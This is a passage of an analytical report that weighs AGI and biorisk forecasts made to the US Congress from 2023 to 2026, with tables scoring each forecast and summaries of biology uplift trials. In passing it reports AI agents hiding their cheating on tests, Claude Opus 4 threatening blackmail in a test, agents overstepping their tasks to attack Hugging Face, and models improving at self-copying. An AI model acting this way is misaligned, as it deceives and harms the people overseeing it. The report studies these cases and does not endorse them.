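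Although Marcus thought AGI was distant, he asked for a cabinet-level agency, a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and the power to recall products afterwards. He had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause, though he supported it "spiritually, not literally", and the pause he wanted was on very large-scale releases. He said a company might offer a new system to a million or ten million people, but not to a hundred million without outside review.

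Marcus told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, why he had turned from technical questions to policy in February 2023. Before GPT-4 came out, he had predicted in an essay that it would invent facts and struggle with physical and psychological reasoning. He had not predicted that Microsoft would keep its chatbot, known as Sydney, available after it urged a journalist to get a divorce. Marcus said he would have withdrawn it temporarily. He was alarmed by how companies handled unreliable systems, a reason for regulation that does not depend on when AGI arrives.

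Altman, who also wanted a new agency, did not dispute the fifty-year estimate. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he had proposed licences with AGI in mind rather than the models available then, and that reaching AGI "may take a long time", though he was not sure. Hirono answered that by then Congress would be dealing with major harms.

### LeCun on fluent machines

LeCun's view carried unusual weight because he had helped to invent the technology by developing convolutional neural networks, the dominant method for recognising images. He also testified before more senators than Amodei. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2023) lists fourteen senators as present on 19 September, while five had attended Amodei's hearing in July.

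LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, admitted that people in the field, himself included, had been surprised by how well large language models worked. Training these models to fill in the blanks in text leads them to form an internal representation of its meaning, style and grammar, but LeCun told the committee not to mistake the resulting fluency for intelligence. He wrote that the models had "limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He added that no robot could clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which a child readily learns to do.

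John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, asked why a field that began in 1956 had suddenly become the only thing anyone talked about. LeCun replied that researchers had repeatedly believed some new idea would lead to machines as intelligent as people, but each idea had solved some problems without producing human-level intelligence. Deep learning, the latest, had produced superhuman performance on fairly narrow tasks, but nobody had found a way to train a machine as efficiently as people or even animals learn, according to Hendrix's transcript.

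That history is a good reason to distrust enthusiasts, just as Russell's story about Rutherford is a reason to distrust skeptics. As for efficiency, a system that needs vast amounts of text to become fluent and still cannot learn a household chore is probably not learning as a child does, and more text may not fill the gap. But a system could match people at most work without learning as they do, if its developers could afford to train it on enough examples.

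LeCun gave no number of years in his written statement, and "quite far" described the technology as it then existed. He may have expected human-level AI much sooner than Marcus did. Two months earlier, Bengio had told the Senate that LeCun shared his estimate of a few years to a couple of decades. If Bengio was right, he and LeCun agreed on the timeline and on the models' weakness at reasoning, and differed mostly about how worried to be.

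LeCun was a vice-president of Meta as well as a scientist, so AI developers gave Congress differing views on how close human-level AI was.

LeCun's view of current systems fitted the policy he recommended, which was open release of many AI models so that others could inspect, improve and build on them. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the hearing, said this reminded him of the promises social media companies had made while leaving guardrails for later. LeCun answered that developers had released open language models for three years and the feared harm had not appeared. A group separate from the designers of Llama 2, Meta's latest model, had spent thousands of hours trying to make it produce dangerous output, and Meta had then let outside hackers try.

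Harris, testifying a year later, objected that a company can never retrieve a model once it has released the weights. This matters more as models become more capable. Three uneventful years with weak models offer some reassurance that weak models are safe to release, but a policy of open release also needs someone to notice when a model is too dangerous to release. LeCun accepted that companies should not open every model, but he did not give the committee a threshold for deciding which ones to withhold.

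### Ding and Montgomery on how people use AI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, testified alongside LeCun and questioned how much it mattered which country made the next breakthrough. He argued that national power follows from productivity, which depends on how widely an economy adopts a technology. He said the United States became the leading economic power in the late nineteenth century because it spread general-purpose technologies such as electricity better than its rivals, though such effects take decades. By his count, 159 American universities met a baseline standard for training AI engineers, compared with 29 in China, so he advised senators to stay calm and not overhype China's abilities.

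If Ding is right, reaching AGI a few months before China would matter much less than Altman's and Clark's arguments suggest. But his history may not fit every use of AI. A country has to wire many factories before electricity makes it much richer, whereas a single laboratory could use an AI system to design a weapon or speed up its own research.

Montgomery also cared more about how AI was used than about its invention. She told senators in May 2023 that AI was "just a tool" and that people could control the systems that existed then. She wanted stricter rules for riskier uses, clear definitions of the high-risk ones, disclosure to people dealing with an AI, and assessments of how riskier systems affected the public. For an election, that would mean disclosing the data behind an algorithm and how well it performed. She told Richard Blumenthal that a company that discriminates in lending or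 hiring is already responsible, whether it relied on a person or software.

She gave senators no estimate of when AGI would arrive, so her disagreement with Altman was about priorities. When Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, asked about regulation, she said that Congress should not delay action on "real risks right now" while it debated creating an agency, because existing regulators could already act in their own fields. Later she added that one danger of any new regime was that it might fail to hold companies accountable for harms they were causing today. This is the clearest statement at these hearings of the worry that preparing for future AI could distract from present harms.

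The senators objected. Coons said the existing regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed. Lindsey Graham could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for what might be the most transformative technology ever. Hirono pointed out that the same chatbot could write a joke or help with election fraud, so regulating it by use would be hard. Montgomery had no chance to answer Hirono, but she told Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine a specialised agency later.

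Hirono's objection is the most damaging of the three because a company that offers one chatbot to the whole public can't list its uses in advance.

### Mitchell and Harris on harms already under way

At the end of the September 2024 hearing, after Saunders had given his 10% estimate for a catastrophically dangerous system, Mitchell questioned the idea behind the forecast. She had worked at Microsoft and Google and was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, but she testified in a personal capacity. She said she could understand a system that did well on many tasks that people also do, but not what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence. She thought it was a mistake to lump the tasks together and call the result human-like.

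Mitchell went further and said that the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" if it did not focus on which tasks the systems should do. She preferred separate models for particular tasks, because researchers could then study inputs and outputs rigorously and keep each model within its purpose. She had mentioned with approval the use of AI to describe photographs for blind people. Testers can check a model that does only this on a wide range of photographs, but they cannot be as thorough with a system that will answer any question from anyone.

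Mitchell's argument is about safety as well as concepts, and people who fear AGI could accept it. It does less to refute the forecasts. A date for "human-level intelligence" means little if nobody can say what the phrase covers, but Saunders had used OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work and is at least partly measurable. Companies also have a strong commercial incentive to build one general model that can do thousands of tasks, and Mitchell did not tell senators how to change that incentive.

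The case for putting present harms first is strongest where those harms are easy to show. Blumenthal cited a survey by Thorn, a group that fights child exploitation, in which one in ten preteens and teenagers said that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children. He also cited a Stanford report that found thousands of known images of child sexual abuse in data used to train AI.

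Harris said he had asked the companies about Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on such data, a few weeks before the hearing. Runway had since taken its copy down from Hugging Face, perhaps as a result, but other copies remained there. Mitchell, who worked for Hugging Face, said that she had not known this and would follow up with him. She added that developers who wanted to check their data might break several laws by searching it. A forecast about AGI could not have helped a senator learn of the remaining copies, and compliance with a rule against hosting such models would have been easy to check.

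Harris had worked on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023, and he said neither team still existed. He expected worse to come, including live audio fakes that could talk to millions of people at once and personalised calls spreading election lies. His main lesson was that voluntary promises fail. When Facebook reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms in 2018, TikTok supplied them instead, and Facebook and Instagram later returned to similar videos to win users back. He asked Congress to make companies liable for their products and to require hard-to-remove marks showing where AI-generated content came from.

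Neither hearing offers much evidence that AGI was crowding out these subjects. When Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified in May 2023, senators asked mostly about elections, copyright, local news, privacy and children. Near the end, he said that the hearing had spent most of its time on current risks, which he thought appropriate, and Marcus said that it had hardly touched the long-term ones. AGI might still draw attention away from these subjects in newsrooms, or money away from them in agencies' budgets.

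### Would the same rules serve both?

Harris told Blumenthal that the date of human-level AI "might not be that important" to him. Stuart Russell had invited Harris to conferences full of researchers who had devoted their careers to stopping AI from wiping out humanity. Harris, a sociologist by training, was unsure what to make of their fears, but he found almost no disagreement with them on policy. Like him, they wanted liability, licensing and registration, and many shared his worry about deepfakes.

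Blumenthal agreed. He said he would not believe anyone who told him he could stop worrying for five or ten years, and he compared AI to pandemics, which may return in a hundred years or in five. Toner had designed her proposals to be useful whether AGI is near or distant. So legislators who disagree about AGI have good reason to pass a first law together.

After that, the measures for present harms and for AGI overlap less. Marking AI-generated images does not stop a foreign government from stealing a model, and liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Tests of whether a model can copy itself do not help a schoolgirl whose classmates have faked pictures of her. A regulator with fifty technical staff would have to divide them between these jobs. Nearly all of them should work on present harms if AGI is fifty years away, but that would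 be reckless if it is three years away. The date therefore matters more for dividing money and staff than for choosing a first set of rules.

### What became of the technical limits

Marcus and LeCun gave reasons to expect a long wait for AGI, and people can check those reasons well before 2073. Later witnesses, most of them testifying for other purposes, told Congress about the abilities those reasons concern.

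| Limit described in 2023 | Who described it | What later witnesses told Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning | Marcus | In 2024 Toner called AI agents "pretty basic". In 2026 Painter said that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating on tests. |
| Weak reasoning | Marcus and LeCun | In 2024 Saunders said that OpenAI had gone from failing to qualify for a computer science competition to winning gold. |
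| No general understanding of harm | Marcus | In 2025 Clark described a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an executive's affair. |
| Learning far less efficient than a person's | LeCun | In 2025 Intrator said that the computing power needed for advanced models had grown about 100,000-fold since 2018. |
| No robot able to clear the table | LeCun | In 2025 Altman said that robots "could" take on routine physical tasks in 2027. |

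Marcus's claim about planning has aged worst. He imagined people in 2043 looking back on systems that could not plan, but AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face little more than three years after he spoke. Reasoning also improved quickly, although his warning about memorised material applies to the competition result, because Saunders did not tell senators whether the problems were new to the model. Weak planning and reasoning were two of Marcus's main grounds for thinking AGI distant, and without them fifty years looks much harder to defend.

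His worry about harm has held up better than his explanation, which was that systems would do damage because they did not understand what harm was. In Kokotajlo's account of the Hugging Face attack, the agents knew they were going beyond their tasks and did so anyway. If that is right, better understanding would not have prevented the attack, and unreliable behaviour is no longer a sign that a system is far from human ability.

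LeCun's claims about learning have held up better, at least in testimony. The growth in computing power that Intrator described fits the idea that models improve mainly by consuming more resources, not by learning as a child does. But this counts against a short timeline only under a demanding definition of AGI. A system that learned to do most office work at enormous expense would satisfy many employers, and an automated AI researcher would not need to be able to load a dishwasher.

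Marcus's offhand range for self-improvement, two to 20 years (May 2025 to May 2043), has held up better than his fifty-year figure. Kokotajlo said in September 2026 that AI already wrote almost all the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, while people still supervised the work. That is well beyond the modest self-improvement Marcus saw in 2023, but short of a system that improves itself without people.

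## Whether the forecasts have come true

Most of the dates witnesses gave Congress have not arrived yet. Saunders's earliest date for AGI is September 2027, and Marcus's fifty-year forecast extends to 2073. The main exception is Amodei's forecast about biological weapons, which covered a period that ended in July 2026. Researchers have tested parts of that forecast directly.

### Status of each forecast in December 2026

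In this table, "not testable" means that nobody can tell whether the forecast came true, because its wording is vague or published evidence is lacking.

| Witness | What would arrive | By when | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2023 | AGI | 2073 | None | Not yet due |
| Marcus, May 2023 | AI that improves itself far more than in 2023 | 2025 to 2043 | None | Not yet due |
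| Amodei, July 2023 | AI able to supply all the missing knowledge for biological misuse | July 2025 to July 2026 | "Substantial risk" | Partly met |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Many more people able to mount a biological attack as a result | July 2025 to July 2026 | "Could" | Not testable on published evidence |
| Amodei, July 2023 | "Extraordinary insights" across many sciences with AI's help | July 2025 to July 2026 | "May" | Partly met |
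| Amodei, July 2023 | Truly autonomous AI | Perhaps not much after July 2026 | None | Partly met |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI | About 2026 to the early 2040s | None | Not yet due |
| Toner, September 2024, on insiders' views | AGI | 2025 to 2027 for some insiders, 2034 to 2044 for many | None | Not yet due |
| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI | September 2027 at the earliest | "Plausible" | Not yet due |
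| Saunders, September 2024 | Something catastrophically dangerous | About 2027 | At least 10% | Not yet due |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI more intelligent than people | 2035 | "Could" | Not yet due |
| Altman, May 2025 | OpenAI agents and advanced coding tools | 2025 | None | Met |
| Altman, May 2025 | Scientific breakthroughs from AI-designed experiments | 2026 | "May" | Partly met |
| Altman, May 2025 | Robots doing routine physical tasks | 2027 | "Could" | Not yet due |
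| Altman, May 2025 | AGI | January 2029 | "Confident" | Not yet due |
| Clark, June 2025, in writing | Powerful AI buildable | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "Could" | Not yet due |
| Clark, June 2025, in answer to a question | "Truly transformative technology" | End of 2026 | "Expect" | Not testable |
| Kokotajlo, September 2026 | Automated AI research | End of 2028 | About 50% | Not yet due |
| Hobbhahn, September 2026 | Fully automated AI researchers at leading laboratories | September 2028 | "Could" | Not yet due |

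None of the nineteen forecasts has clearly proved wrong, largely because of hedges such as "could" and "may". Only Saunders and Kokotajlo attached a probability to a date.

Altman's forecast for 2025 was the easiest to meet. OpenAI released Codex, an agent that writes software, and another agent that could operate websites for users. But OpenAI decides what it releases and when, so this success is weak evidence of how well Altman can predict AI progress in general.

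His forecast for 2026 has some support. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that in August, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, said generative AI had helped compose a complete, working genome for the first time. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. AI designed the organism but not the experiment, and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a breakthrough.

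Amodei also told senators that within two to three years AI might help produce extraordinary insights in many fields of science and engineering, and that this would revolutionize scientific discovery. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This falls short of a revolution, at least in the sciences that depend on physical experiments.

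Amodei's remark that truly autonomous AI was "maybe not much longer" than two to three years away was vague, but it has held up fairly well. About three years later, OpenAI's agents went beyond the tasks people had set them and attacked Hugging Face. But this happened during a test that people had started, so it falls short of an AI pursuing its own projects in the world. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has also reported fast improvement in models' ability to copy themselves, a danger Amodei expected to follow the biological ones, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

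### What would count as success for the biological forecast

Amodei predicted that models might soon supply all the knowledge people lacked for biological misuse, and that many more people could then do harm. The first prediction could come true without the second if something other than a lack of knowledge was stopping attackers.

He also described the harm differently in his written and spoken testimony. He wrote that AI "could greatly widen the range of actors with the technical capability" for a large attack. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, his spoken opening referred to "enabling many more actors to carry out" such attacks. More has to happen for the spoken forecast to come true, because skill alone does not produce an attack. It is also harder to check, because researchers can measure skill far more easily than willingness to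 kill.

The written forecast applied only if developers lacked adequate safeguards. The largest laboratory trial met that condition by testing models with their safeguards switched off.

### Whether models can supply the missing knowledge

In early 2024, about six months after Amodei testified, RAND and OpenAI each studied whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks or complete related tasks. RAND asked people to plan an attack with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. OpenAI gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks related to biological threats, and let half of each group use a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model among the biologists and 0.25 points higher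 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

In both studies, participants gave written answers and did no laboratory work. The results fit Amodei's description of the 2023 models as incomplete and unreliable, and the studies are now useful mainly as a starting point.

Models improved quickly after that. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models first matched experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and then exceeded them by up to 60%. They were also up to 90% better than experts at helping people troubleshoot laboratory experiments. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

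A model that can solve a problem may still fail to help a beginner solve it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 57 novices, who worked on eight sets of difficult computer-based biology problems. Some could use several leading models, while others had only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, novices with the models outperformed experts who had only the internet.

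The last comparison favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues gave novices ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some of the novices also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which most people lack. Still, the fourfold gain is too large for these problems to explain, because the novices without AI had ample time too.

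AI models often did better alone than novices did using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28%, and the newest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The novices failed to use much of the models' ability. Better habits or software might help them use more of it, even if the models never improved.

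According to Transformer, the AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as they were with only the internet, and it checked the protocols in a laboratory.

By the end of Amodei's forecast period, models could supply much of the specialised knowledge that he had said people could not find on Google. It is harder to establish that they could supply "all the missing pieces", in his phrase, because a single wrong instruction can ruin a procedure with dozens of steps, and models were still giving wrong instructions in the summer of 2025.

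### Whether novices could use the knowledge in a laboratory

The best evidence on this comes from a trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran between June and August 2025, as Amodei's window opened. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group had internet access, and the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone through tasks that model the main steps of making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

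Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap this small could easily be due to chance. If the computer test results had carried over, the group with AI would have done several times better.

The detailed results are more favorable to Amodei's forecast. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They also succeeded about six days sooner at the simplest of the core tasks. After pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, and a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

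The trial was too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to finish the core sequence without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect."

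The trial is also hard to compare with a real attack because some of its conditions made the task easier and others made it harder. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention. But they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or work for longer than eight weeks. An attacker with a year to work, help from a friend trained in biology, and access to the models of late 2026 would have a better chance than anyone in the trial.

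Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. This makes sense if the difficulty is partly physical, since a video can show how to handle a delicate sample much better than a paragraph of text can. During the trial, participants with AI grew less confident that it was helping them, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

### Experts expected a larger effect

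The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict results on wet lab skill uplift before anyone knew them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results. The sample included 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
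|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected AI to help more than it did. The virologists, who knew most about the work, were the least accurate, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The sample had only 17 virologists, so the size of the gaps between the groups is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues judged the order of the groups to be robust.

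Amodei made a similar inference in 2023 with far less evidence, judging what people could do from what models could answer. In 2025, people who followed the field closely overestimated how much models' answers would help people, though the same forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast models' test scores would rise.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore expected the risk to rise by much less than novices' success rate, which implies that they saw other obstacles as important.

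Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that no AI-enabled biological attack on the scale Amodei fears has happened. The forecasters put the annual odds so low that a year without a disaster was nearly certain whether or not Amodei was right. Attacks with biological weapons were already rare because "most people don't want to do terrorism", according to David Manheim, a researcher quoted in the article.

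### Bad advice or clumsy hands

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND published a new analysis of Active Site's trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). It concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose the right materials at a computer before doing anything by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task. By that count, about one in five of those who chose correctly succeeded, and the others seemed to have failed because they lacked practical skill.

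Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks for what they had used in their last attempt. Many had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By this count, 27 people had chosen the wrong materials and four more had chosen the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, so the 12 successes amount to a success rate of 41%.

The analysts found that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that the 2026 models do not. The older models also did badly on poorly written questions, which beginners often ask. If bad advice caused many of the failures, a repeat of the trial with newer models should show a larger effect. That would help Amodei's case, because he predicted what models would do by mid-2026 and the trial ended nearly a year earlier.

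The new analysis also has limits. Of the 29 people who made the right choices, only 12 (41%) succeeded. Those 29 may have been more able to begin with, in which case 41% overstates how often an average participant would succeed with perfect advice. A newer model gives better answers, but novices may not ask for them, recognise them or follow them.

Only a trial with novices and 2026 models could settle this, and nobody has published one. The median prediction from Parry and colleagues' forecasters was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% in 2030. They predicted this before Rodriguez and colleagues published their account of the failures.

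### What the companies did about biological risk

According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because its own trials had shown notable gains for novices planning to acquire such weapons, Zhang and colleagues note. Anthropic made this change 22 months after Amodei testified and two months before the earliest date in his written forecast.

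These decisions support Amodei's claim of a "substantial risk" more than they support his claim about attackers. A company that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to act but has not shown that the danger exists. Anthropic was also applying its own standard to its own model.

Tests of people with more training have produced clearer results. In a 2026 trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a virology planning task with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, though the judges considered none of the plans fully viable. OpenAI's 2024 study also found a larger gain among biologists than among students. AI may therefore make a few skilled people more dangerous first, whereas Amodei mainly warned senators about many unskilled ones. In a 2026 essay quoted by Transformer, he warned about both groups and added that experts might be able to cause even greater destruction.

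Safeguards on company-run models do not cover models that anyone can download and modify. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says that her team found several such models nearly as capable as the leading ones, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. Amodei raised this possibility with senators in 2023. Even with protected models, 89.6% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

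Guerra also explains that this does not settle the matter, because getting information from a model is one small step in an attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test an agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Researchers have found it very hard to test the whole process at once, so each study measures one part, and the overall risk may be greater or smaller than the separate results suggest.

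The British government has taken the risk seriously enough to fund an AI Biosecurity Lab. Hindustan Times reports that the government set up the lab in the autumn of 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The published evidence suggests Amodei was mostly right about how much the models would know. Nobody has shown that this knowledge would let many more people carry out an attack, and the one large trial found little sign of it among novices using 2025 models. His warning was useful to legislators because developers did need better safeguards on roughly the schedule he gave. But his spoken testimony, taken literally, implied a far more dangerous 2026 than the evidence supports.

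### How close companies are to automating AI research

Kokotajlo's forecast has two years left to run, so for now there is only indirect evidence about it. The evidence from coding favours his forecast. He told senators that AI wrote almost all the code at leading companies, and Amodei wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced systems it had tested could complete software tasks that would take a human expert more than an hour. Companies have released stronger models since, so that figure is best treated as a minimum.

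According to the forecasting site FutureSearch (2026), Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model's abilities and risks, lists the thresholds for automating and for accelerating AI research as "not reached". In October 2026 FutureSearch judged that Google DeepMind was still well short of the level at which it would raise an alert. It put the chance of a reported crossing by the end of 2027 at about 31%.

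A company can automate most of its coding and still be far from automating its research. For example, if researchers spent 40% of their time writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results, eliminating the coding time would shorten a ten-week project to six weeks. That is a large gain, but it would not transform the pace of progress unless AI also shortened the remaining six weeks. How much automation would speed up AI progress is still uncertain, according to IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a think tank report from August 2026.

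In the laboratory trial, models that beat experts on written tests gave novices little help in a physical laboratory. The gap between test scores and useful work should be smaller in AI research, which happens on computers, where an agent can run its own experiments. But some gap probably remains, because experiments on large models cost money and take time however capable the agent is.

Company leaders outside Congress have given dates similar to Kokotajlo's. Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Hassabis said in 2025 that one was a few years away. They may have seen better evidence than outsiders, but they are also talking about projects they run. The term "automated AI researcher" can also mean anything from a capable assistant to a replacement for the whole staff. FutureSearch had the same problem with another milestone, an "autonomous" research system.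 It put the chance at 43%, largely because it was unsure whether a company's earlier announcement already met the definition.

### What Kokotajlo's 50% implies for 2027

Kokotajlo gave a probability only for the end of 2028, but it also implies something about earlier dates. The following is arithmetic, not his forecast.

Assume that the chance of success is the same every month. There are 27 months from October 2026 to December 2028. If the chance of no success over all 27 months is 50%, the chance of no success in any single month is the 27th root of 0.5, or about 0.975. Each month therefore carries a chance of about 2.5%. The end of 2027 comes after 15 months, so the chance of success by then is:

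1 − 0.5^(15/27) ≈ 0.32, or 32%.

If 2027 ended without automated research, the chance of achieving it in the following 12 months would be about 27%, because the monthly chance would not have changed. A forecaster who had started at 50% for the end of 2028 should then drop to 27% without changing any opinion about the technology. Someone who still said 50% would have become more optimistic about the speed of progress.

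A constant monthly chance is probably wrong, since Kokotajlo expects AI to get better at research over time. If the monthly chance instead grew steadily, so that the tenth month was ten times as likely as the first to bring success, his 50% by the end of 2028 would imply only about 20% by the end of 2027. His 50% forecast is therefore compatible with quite different views about the next year.

The 32% and FutureSearch's 31% are not directly comparable because they concern different events. Kokotajlo was speaking of full automation of research at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. FutureSearch was estimating whether Google would report that it had crossed one of its own thresholds. Google could report that before research was fully automated, or still not have reported it afterward.

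### Scoring the 50%

On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Kokotajlo's 50% forecast will therefore score 0.25 at the end of 2028 whether Anthropic and OpenAI have completely automated their research or made no progress.

Earlier dates can discriminate better. Take the 32% by the end of 2027 and compare it with an invented skeptic who says 5%.

| Outcome by the end of 2027 | Score at 32% | Score at 5% |
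|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research exists | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| It does not | 0.10 | 0.0025 |

The skeptic does better if the event doesn't happen and much worse if it does. But one outcome would not prove who had the better judgement, because an event with a 32% chance fails to happen about two times in three. Parry and colleagues ranked their forecasters on 12 questions with known answers and still warned that their comparison of the groups was noisy. No witness has given Congress anything like 12 dated probabilities, so nobody could rank the witnesses this way.

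### The AGI dates that fall due next

Clark's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 is the first of the AGI-like forecasts to come due. The wording "could be buildable" is too hedged for a clear verdict, but observers can look for AI that meets Anthropic's standard of matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

A system that good would presumably be able to do AI research well, since that is one of the disciplines in which companies most want help. Google did not claim in the autumn of 2026 that Argon could do this, so at least one leading company had apparently not met Clark's standard a few months before his deadline. Anthropic may be ahead of Google, but it would have to be far ahead for Clark's forecast to come true.

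Altman's forecast, which runs until January 2029, is easier to meet because he defined AGI as human-level problem-solving in many fields. Models have already passed human level on written biology tests. If AGI must also do the work in those fields, the evidence so far suggests it is further away than test scores alone would indicate.

The period Saunders described to senators will probably end in September 2027. If AGI has not arrived by then, he will not have been wrong, because he said only that it was plausible. If it has, his forecast will look better than most of the others in the table, and LeCun's 2023 view that AI was "quite far" from human intelligence will look much worse. Bengio's range began in 2026 and runs for about another 15 years, so it will not have ended by September 2027.

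## Whether witnesses' interests make their forecasts unreliable

When the head of an AI company forecasts AGI to Congress, he is also forecasting what his company may soon be worth. Critics have dismissed the executives' testimony for this reason, but the insiders who testified against the companies had motives of their own.

### What the critics allege

Some critics think executives exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive. Investors will pay more for a company that may soon build it, and researchers will want to work there. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products as so good that they are bad.

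Other critics allege regulatory capture. In June 2026, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposal was sure to bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios to sell its products.

Strict rules can help a large company because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose tests, audits and security staff cost $30 million a year. A company with revenue of $30 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $60 million would spend half. But a small start-up would pay nothing under a rule that covered only companies training the largest models. In 2023 Altman wanted oversight to focus heavily on the few companies able to train such models, including his own,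 according to GeekWire. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counted roughly five frontier labs, so such a rule would mainly hurt a company trying to join them.

Capture can also produce weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, none at all, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. A critic can therefore call a request for strict rules an attempt to shut out rivals, and a request for light ones an attempt to escape supervision. Because critics can make the accusation whatever a company requests, it is not evidence about any particular request. The rules a company leaves out are more informative. Silicon Republic's *What you need to know about the Sam Altman hearing* pointed out that in 2023 Altman did not propose making companies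 disclose their training data or restricting their use of copyrighted works. Both rules could have cost OpenAI a lot of money.

Former employees usually have less money at stake, but they may gain attention from a warning or hold convictions that no evidence would change. In 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Kokotajlo published an essay imagining AI progress up to 2026. He therefore did not invent his interest in short timelines to promote a later career, but his belief in rapid progress also did not come from anything he saw at the company.

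### How far to discount an interested witness

An interested witness can still be right. The listener's problem is that he might have said the same thing if he were wrong.

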